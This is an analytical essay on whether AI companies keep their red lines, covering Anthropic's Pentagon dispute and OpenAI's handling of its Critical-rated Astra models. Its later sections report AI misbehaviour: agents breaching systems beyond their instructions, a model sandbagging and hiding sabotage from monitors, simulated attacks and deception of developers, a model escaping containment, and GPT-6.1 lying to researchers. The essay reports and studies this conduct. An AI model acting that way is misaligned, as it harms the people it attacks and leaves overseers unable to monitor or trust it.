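On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He noted that the full court had reversed three major rulings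 in favour of the executive since 2018.

If the ruling stands, other suppliers will have to be more careful about what they refuse. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A company that wants to restrict military use may now decide it is safer to leave the restriction out of a contract.

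### Did the use move to a rival?

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, which sounded very close to what Anthropic had asked for. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes, and its clause on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or the department's own policy required human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, OpenAI's limit could shrink without any change to the contract, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same.

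After criticism, OpenAI amended the agreement in early March. The new text said that, consistent with existing law, nobody would intentionally use the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. This was a real addition, but it covered only intentional surveillance, and one of Anthropic's worries was that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

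In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's original deal "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was lies. But he was criticizing a competitor that had just taken over a customer Anthropic was losing.

Google's reported terms from April are weaker still, because the Pentagon agrees that it should avoid the same two uses but Google can't veto a lawful decision.

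If the Pentagon lawfully bought the phone locations of ten million Americans from a data broker and wanted a model to work out who meets whom, Anthropic could say that its contract forbids this even if the law allows it. OpenAI could object under its amended text, but the Pentagon might answer that the analysis was lawful and that its real targets were foreigners. Google could remind the Pentagon that they had both agreed this should not happen, but could not prevent it.

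Anthropic's refusal therefore can't have done much to keep AI out of such uses if the Pentagon wanted them. The Pentagon needs only one company to agree. If four companies could supply a suitable model and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is about 6%.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon wanted to use AI for the surveillance or killing that Anthropic refused to support. According to Fox News, the military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran but says that humans make the final decisions. Officials may have cared more about establishing that no supplier could limit them than about either use. There is no public evidence that another company's model has since been used for either purpose.

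Anthropic's refusal may still have affected what rivals signed. OpenAI and Google both ended up with written language on the same two subjects, surveillance and weapons, and some of their employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Accepting the Pentagon's terms that spring without mentioning either subject would have been awkward for both companies. But such language might also have made it easier to sign a contract that their staff would otherwise have resisted.

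### Kept and dropped in the same week

On 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework that dropped its promise to pause. Two days later it refused to drop its limits on military use. The same leaders made both decisions in the same week, so a change of management or a sudden shortage of money can't explain the difference. Comparing the two decisions is therefore unusually useful for testing rival explanations of why red lines last.

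| Explanation | Military limits (kept) | Promise to pause (dropped) | Does it explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Two short phrases with disputed edges | Long, detailed text that relied on uncertain tests | Hardly |
| Salience | Mostly differences in kind | Gradual growth in a model's abilities | Yes |
| Publicity | Public for a shorter time, but under intense attention | Well advertised since 2023 | Only if attention at the moment of decision matters |
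| Cost of keeping | Perhaps billions, and immediate | Perhaps years without a new model, but not yet due | Yes, if leaders looked ahead |
| Ability to comply alone | Anthropic only had to refuse | Anthropic could stop, but could not build the safeguards alone | Partly |

Precision does not explain well whether a line holds, because neither line was a clear rule in practice. The military limits depended on words like "mass" and "autonomous", and the parties had already argued about whether the contract covered a particular operation. The safety framework had many pages of definitions and procedures, but they were little help once Anthropic could no longer tell whether its models had crossed a threshold.

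Salience is a better explanation. Most people can see a difference between a weapon that a person fires and one that decides for itself, even if they disagree about cases in between. There is no such clear boundary between one model and the next when the new one is only slightly better at biology. The word "mass" left some room for negotiation, but Hegseth asked Anthropic to allow everything lawful, rather than to move the boundary a little. When the demand is to abandon a limit completely, it is easy to see what giving in would mean. He might have got further by asking for small exceptions over several months.

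Anthropic kept its military limits but not its promise to pause, even though the pause was better known. It had advertised the pause for more than two years, and researchers and officials had relied on it, whereas the military limits became widely known only when the dispute reached the newspapers in early 2026. Publicity alone therefore can't explain the difference, but the two decisions also came about in different circumstances. Anthropic chose when to change its framework and published its reasons with the new text, whereas Hegseth set a deadline and threatened the company over the military limits. Had Amodei signed on 27 February, everyone, including every other government that wanted something from Anthropic, would have concluded that threats worked on it.

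The Pentagon may therefore have strengthened the line by attacking it so openly. In an essay a month earlier, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses in democracies, which would have made a retreat more embarrassing for him. This partly supports the idea of audience costs, though the effect depends on the audience watching at the right moment.

Which commitment was the greater burden on Anthropic depends on when the burden is measured. In February, Anthropic was about to lose a customer, and perhaps much more, over its military limits. Its pause commitment was no burden then, because no model had triggered a pause. If companies simply dropped whichever commitment hurt most at the time, Anthropic would have dropped the military limits and kept the pause commitment, but it did the opposite.

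Cost is a better explanation if Anthropic's leaders were looking further ahead. Suppose refusing a contract would definitely cost Larkfield $3 billion, and its promise to pause has a 40% chance of stopping it from building new models for three years, at $10 billion a year. The expected cost of the promise is 0.4 × $30 billion, or $12 billion, so Larkfield would save more by dropping the promise than by accepting the contract. Anthropic has not published any such estimate, but its leaders expected that a model might reach one of the higher thresholds within two years.

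Anthropic could keep its military limits without anyone's help, by refusing to sign. It could also have kept its promise to pause by stopping. The main difference was that the pause had no clear end, because Anthropic might have waited years for safeguards that it thought no company could build alone.

Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is harder to explain. It argued that pausing alone would do little good if careless developers carried on, but it rejected the same argument for weapons and surveillance. That argument would have justified signing the Pentagon's contract, since OpenAI was ready to supply the department and Anthropic could at least have advised on safety from the inside.

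The two decisions can be reconciled. Refusing the contract kept Claude out of uses for which Amodei thought it too unreliable, whatever other companies did. It also let Anthropic keep developing models, while a long pause could have ended its influence over the technology. But a company that believes it shouldn't take part in something dangerous, even if others will, could apply the same reasoning to training a dangerous model. Anthropic came close to saying so in 2023, when it wrote that the risks of other companies' models did not excuse its own.

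The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic's leaders still believed in the military limits but no longer believed in the promise to pause. Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", while Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the framework, thought the promise to pause had been badly designed. If so, a red line's design matters less than whether the people in charge would still choose it today.

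Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations. Salience, long-term cost, attention and the leaders' beliefs all differed between the two promises in ways that fit the outcomes, so any one of them could have been decisive, or it may have taken several together. The two decisions may also have influenced each other. A company criticized for dropping one famous promise has an extra reason to keep another, and Anthropic's leaders may have found it easier to defend the new framework while they were visibly giving up money over the Pentagon contract.

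Anthropic also refused before anyone knew what the consequences would be. It had good lawyers and a plausible case, and a month later a judge blocked most of the punishment. If the full appeals court upholds the designation, the next company given such an ultimatum will know that it could lose.

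## Do companies stop when their own tests say they should?

No model had triggered Anthropic's promise to pause by the time the company dropped it, so nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept it. OpenAI's promise was tested in August 2026, when the company announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level in its safety framework, at which it had promised to halt development. It released Astra to the public less than a month later. Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on the terms of its promise, which it had rewritten in 2025.

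### What OpenAI had promised

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model from Low to Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. Testers rated each model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI would develop a model further only if its rating with safeguards was High or lower, and release it only if that rating was Medium or lower. OpenAI could therefore still develop or release a model rated Critical without safeguards if it showed that safeguards lowered the rating enough. It could continue working to make the model safer in the meantime.

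OpenAI included a hypothetical case that closely resembles Astra. In it, staff find a better way to prompt a model and forecast that the next one will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training that model until it has safeguards that reduce the risk to High, and outside auditors confirm the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this system. It stopped rating models with their safeguards in place because it had decided that rerunning the same capability tests on a protected model was a mistake. The criticism is reasonable, since a model that refuses every test question may still answer someone who knows how to get around its safeguards. But OpenAI replaced the rating with a judgement about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is harder for outsiders to check.

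| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cyber ability | Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in all software, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | The same, except that finding flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems is enough |
| Further development | Only if the rating with safeguards is High or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; safeguards must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development |
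| Release | Only if the rating with safeguards is Medium or lower | Only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and testers are available |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on three conditions |

The new threshold was stricter in one respect, because a model can reach it without being able to break into every program. Under the old wording, OpenAI might have been able to argue that Astra had not reached the threshold.

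OpenAI's obligations at the threshold became less clear. Read literally, the halt would last only until the company had specified a suitable standard, which it could do by writing a document, though another clause also required it to have actual safeguards. OpenAI had not yet written the standard. The framework's appendix gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. Even for the High safeguards, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

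The clause about rivals also drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, stay more protective than the rival, and share evidence that it is.

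That is tighter than the clause Anthropic had at the time, which did not require it to stay ahead of the careless company. Still, the minimum level of safeguards depends on how careless the rival is. Suppose Larkfield adopts the tighter clause and scores its own safeguards at 90 out of 100. If a rival releases a similar model with safeguards scoring 40, Larkfield may lower its own to 41, and if another rival's score 20, it may go down to 21. Only the condition about overall risk would stop it, and Larkfield could say that its own model adds little risk.

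OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't have to announce when this factor changes a decision. The company acknowledged no adjustment in its posts about Astra, so it apparently did not invoke the clause, but outsiders can't tell how much rivals' models affected its judgement.

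### From the first warning to the release

The summer's events began with the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July and which did not involve Astra. OpenAI traced the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The company had made both models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their abilities.

On 7 August, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after several days of tests, the company had concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better encryption of the weights. Work that met the requirements could continue. OpenAI also began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent,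 including during training.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. The company was moving safety research into the new secure environments first. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

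OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it formally declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In tests on 20 serious, recently found flaws in V8, a browser component, Astra had also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

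The company released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first public warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

### Which event caused which pause

OpenAI's two-week training pause that summer was probably a response to the break-in, not a result of its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the break-in to make its training systems more secure. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates that pause to July. If that is right, it began before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra. Fortune (2026) made it easy to credit the framework by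 reporting the pause alongside the Astra finding and explaining that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing once a model reached Critical. OpenAI encouraged this reading a little by telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

| What OpenAI did | When | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped running its top models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored this work case by case | After the break-in | Hugging Face |
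| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | After the break-in | Hugging Face |
| Held back its largest training run | Until 28 August | Probably both |
| Stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | From 7 August | The Critical threshold |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | From 7 August | The Critical threshold |
| Delayed Astra's release and restricted its strongest hacking abilities | August and September | Mostly the Critical threshold |

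The most famous part of the slowdown, the two-week pause in training, is therefore poor evidence that capability thresholds work. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI was facing angry politicians and, soon, a lawsuit. A company that had never published a framework might also have stopped training in that situation.

The threshold still seems to have affected how OpenAI handled Astra. The company stopped part of the work within a day of finding that the model might be Critical, even though Astra had not attacked anybody and there was no embarrassing incident to respond to. The break-in may have made stopping easier, since engineers were already building the secure environments that Astra would need. It may also have made managers more willing to believe the test results. One case can't show what they would have done without the break-in.

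### Two readings of the Astra decision

On the favourable reading, OpenAI kept to its red line. It acted when it could no longer rule out that Astra was dangerous, rather than waiting until it was sure, much as Anthropic had when it added its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. It told the public and the White House, accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and kept the most dangerous abilities away from most customers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

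People who favour this reading can also point out that OpenAI never promised to abandon a Critical model. Both versions of the framework let it continue once it had adequate safeguards, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to end. The 27-day halt may simply mean that OpenAI worked quickly, especially as it had been preparing since July.

Decent evidence suggests that the safeguards improved. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

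On the unfavourable reading, OpenAI turned a promise to stop into a condition that it judged for itself. The 2025 text required it to "halt further development", but on 7 August it stopped only the activities that fell short of its new security requirements, which it announced in the same post as the finding. If those requirements counted as the missing Critical standard, the halt ended on the day it was due to begin. Otherwise, OpenAI should have stopped all capability work on Astra until it had such a standard.

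The order of events also supports OpenAI's critics. When the company formally classified Astra as Critical, it had already decided that Astra was fit for release, and four days earlier it had resumed its largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra. The public never saw OpenAI declare a model Critical and then wait. This could be innocent, because it is better to take precautions before the evidence is complete than afterwards. But the order also spared OpenAI from announcing that it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, an announcement Karnofsky says companies feel pressure to avoid.

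OpenAI had published no pass mark, so nobody outside the company could have predicted when the safeguards would be sufficient. With a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past the model at least once, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success. OpenAI also uses filters, monitoring and bans, so the true chance of completing an attack should be far lower. A Critical standard would have specified how low it has to be. OpenAI did not report what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended in any of its four announcements about Astra.

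OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage. OpenAI noted that Astra did this mostly under instruction and broke security rules less often than Sol overall. Still, OpenAI released Astra after learning that monitoring, one of the main safeguards behind that decision, had become less reliable.

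A later outside test was less reassuring. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 28 September, 25 days after the release. In simulations, Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers, argued against accurate security reviews from fake accounts and put malicious code into open-source projects. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in the real world, though it also attacked targets it described as real. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Both results could be correct, since the tests measured different things, but they show how much a verdict of "sufficient" can depend on who chooses the tests.

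The threshold forced OpenAI to do some expensive work before it continued, which is more than many sceptics expected. But it did not produce a full halt, and OpenAI alone decided how long the partial one would last. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* similarly calls the training pause narrower than the word "pause" implies.

The delay was also short. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* argued at the time that the real test was whether the slowdown would hold under commercial pressure, and noted that there was no referee. A few weeks is a meaningful loss when rivals release new models every month or two, but it is far less than the years Anthropic feared it might have to wait for its higher safeguards. Astra therefore supports the pattern at Anthropic, which kept its promise while the safeguards were within reach, but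 it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if safeguards were out of reach.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it "expected" to update the text before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. In the imaginary case from 2023, the company had six months' warning. In 2026, it learned about Astra from a few days of tests on a model that already existed, and it judged Astra against the old text while rewriting it. OpenAI had not promised to finish the update in time, but the delay meant it had to decide what a Critical model needed while one was waiting for release.

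### Stopping without a threshold

OpenAI had planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This looked like the company's most expensive decision of the autumn, and OpenAI cited no threshold for it.

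OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things nobody had asked it to do. According to Jackson, it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more willing to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

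The timing was bad for OpenAI, whose annual developer conference was the next day, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thinks the company deserves credit for the decision and doubts that it was a publicity stunt, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But OpenAI had released the first version of Astra less than a month earlier and could still sell it. It also said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so at most it had lost a product launch and some months of work.

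The framework may have played some part. A model with Critical abilities needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour as well as against malicious users, and a deceptive model would make those safeguards harder to build. But OpenAI has published no limit on how often a model may deceive people before the company has to hold it back, so outsiders didn't know where "the bar" was before GPT-6.1 failed to reach it.

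Three days earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models for the second time that summer, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links the pause to a separate incident on 20 September, when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to the company, as with Astra.

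Anthropic held back with even less of a trigger, since no incident had prompted it to. On 30 November its chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he said that Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The company had decided to "require a higher standard" than it could then meet.

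The six-week delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Version 3 of its policy still required a delay in some circumstances, but Amodei presented this one as voluntary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He had argued that a company could do little good by stopping alone, so the delay is some evidence that he will accept a small disadvantage for safety. People would have known more in advance if he had promised to do so.

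The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

A long delay can have a small effect. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, would have finished pretraining its next model on 1 February, but the model also depends on a new training method that won't be ready until 1 March. A six-week delay moves the end of pretraining to 15 March but makes the model only two weeks late, because Larkfield would have spent the other four weeks waiting for the method anyway. If a rival releases a similar model on 4 March, the world gets that level of ability only three days later than it would have.

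The estimate depends on a model of AI progress that nobody can check against experience, so the exact number of days deserves little trust. It also doesn't measure Anthropic's main aim. If the company uses the six weeks to protect its model weights from theft, the delay may be well worth it even if dangerous AI arrives on the same date. But the estimate suggests that one company's pause would give the world little extra time to prepare. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

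### What a written threshold adds

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that thresholds hardly matter. OpenAI didn't need a threshold to stop training after Hugging Face, shelve GPT-6.1 or pause again in September, and Anthropic delayed a model after repealing its promise to do so. In each case the company's leaders wanted to be careful, at least for a few weeks. By using their discretion, they also dealt with a problem that capability thresholds handle badly. GPT-6.1's main fault was its behaviour, and a company that checked only its models' capabilities might have released it.

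A threshold can set in advance when a company should address a model's risks. OpenAI had settled its definition of Critical cyber ability more than a year before it tested Astra, so it could not have shaped the definition to suit that model. It then published its finding within a day. When a company relies on discretion, its leaders can choose when to address the risks, and they may find it easier to be cautious after a launch than before one. A threshold helps less if the company notices late that a model has reached it, or rewrites the definition first.

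Outsiders can also compare what a company does with what it wrote. Because the framework contained the word "halt", journalists and critics could ask why OpenAI had halted only some of the work on Astra. Nobody could make a similar complaint about GPT-6.1, since OpenAI had not published the bar that the model failed. Anthropic's delay is also hard to check, because the company announced it at the end of November, after it had begun, and few outsiders would have known when pretraining was due to start. If Anthropic had quietly gone ahead on schedule, it would have broken no promise and nobody would have asked it to explain.

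The least visible benefit may be that a threshold helps cautious employees. Suppose a training run at Larkfield costs $2 million a day to leave idle, and a security engineer thinks it should stop. Without a threshold, she has to convince her managers that the danger justifies spending $2 million a day. With one, she only has to show that the model passed the test and that the required controls are missing, and the managers have to explain why they want to continue. OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a possible violation and ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive information. There is no public evidence that anyone had to use these rights over Astra. The safety researcher Boaz Barak said he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution", which suggests that staff and leaders mostly agreed.

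That agreement makes Astra an easier test than it looks. A written threshold matters most when the people in charge would rather not stop, and in August 2026 OpenAI's leaders had reasons to slow down. The company had just suffered an embarrassing break-in, they were publicly calling for slower development, and they could expect the safeguards to be ready within weeks.

Jackson objects that the public should not have to depend on a company's leaders being in this mood. He points out that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain its models, and that it apparently waited several weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He also worries that competitors will take advantage when one company holds back. He wants governments to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a power that embedded evaluators would not have.

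OpenAI could make its own threshold harder to reinterpret without waiting for a law. By early December, it had apparently not published the revised framework it promised in August. The most useful addition to that framework would be the Critical standard that was missing when Astra arrived, including which test results would count as failure. OpenAI would then have to write down what should stop the next model before knowing how it performs.
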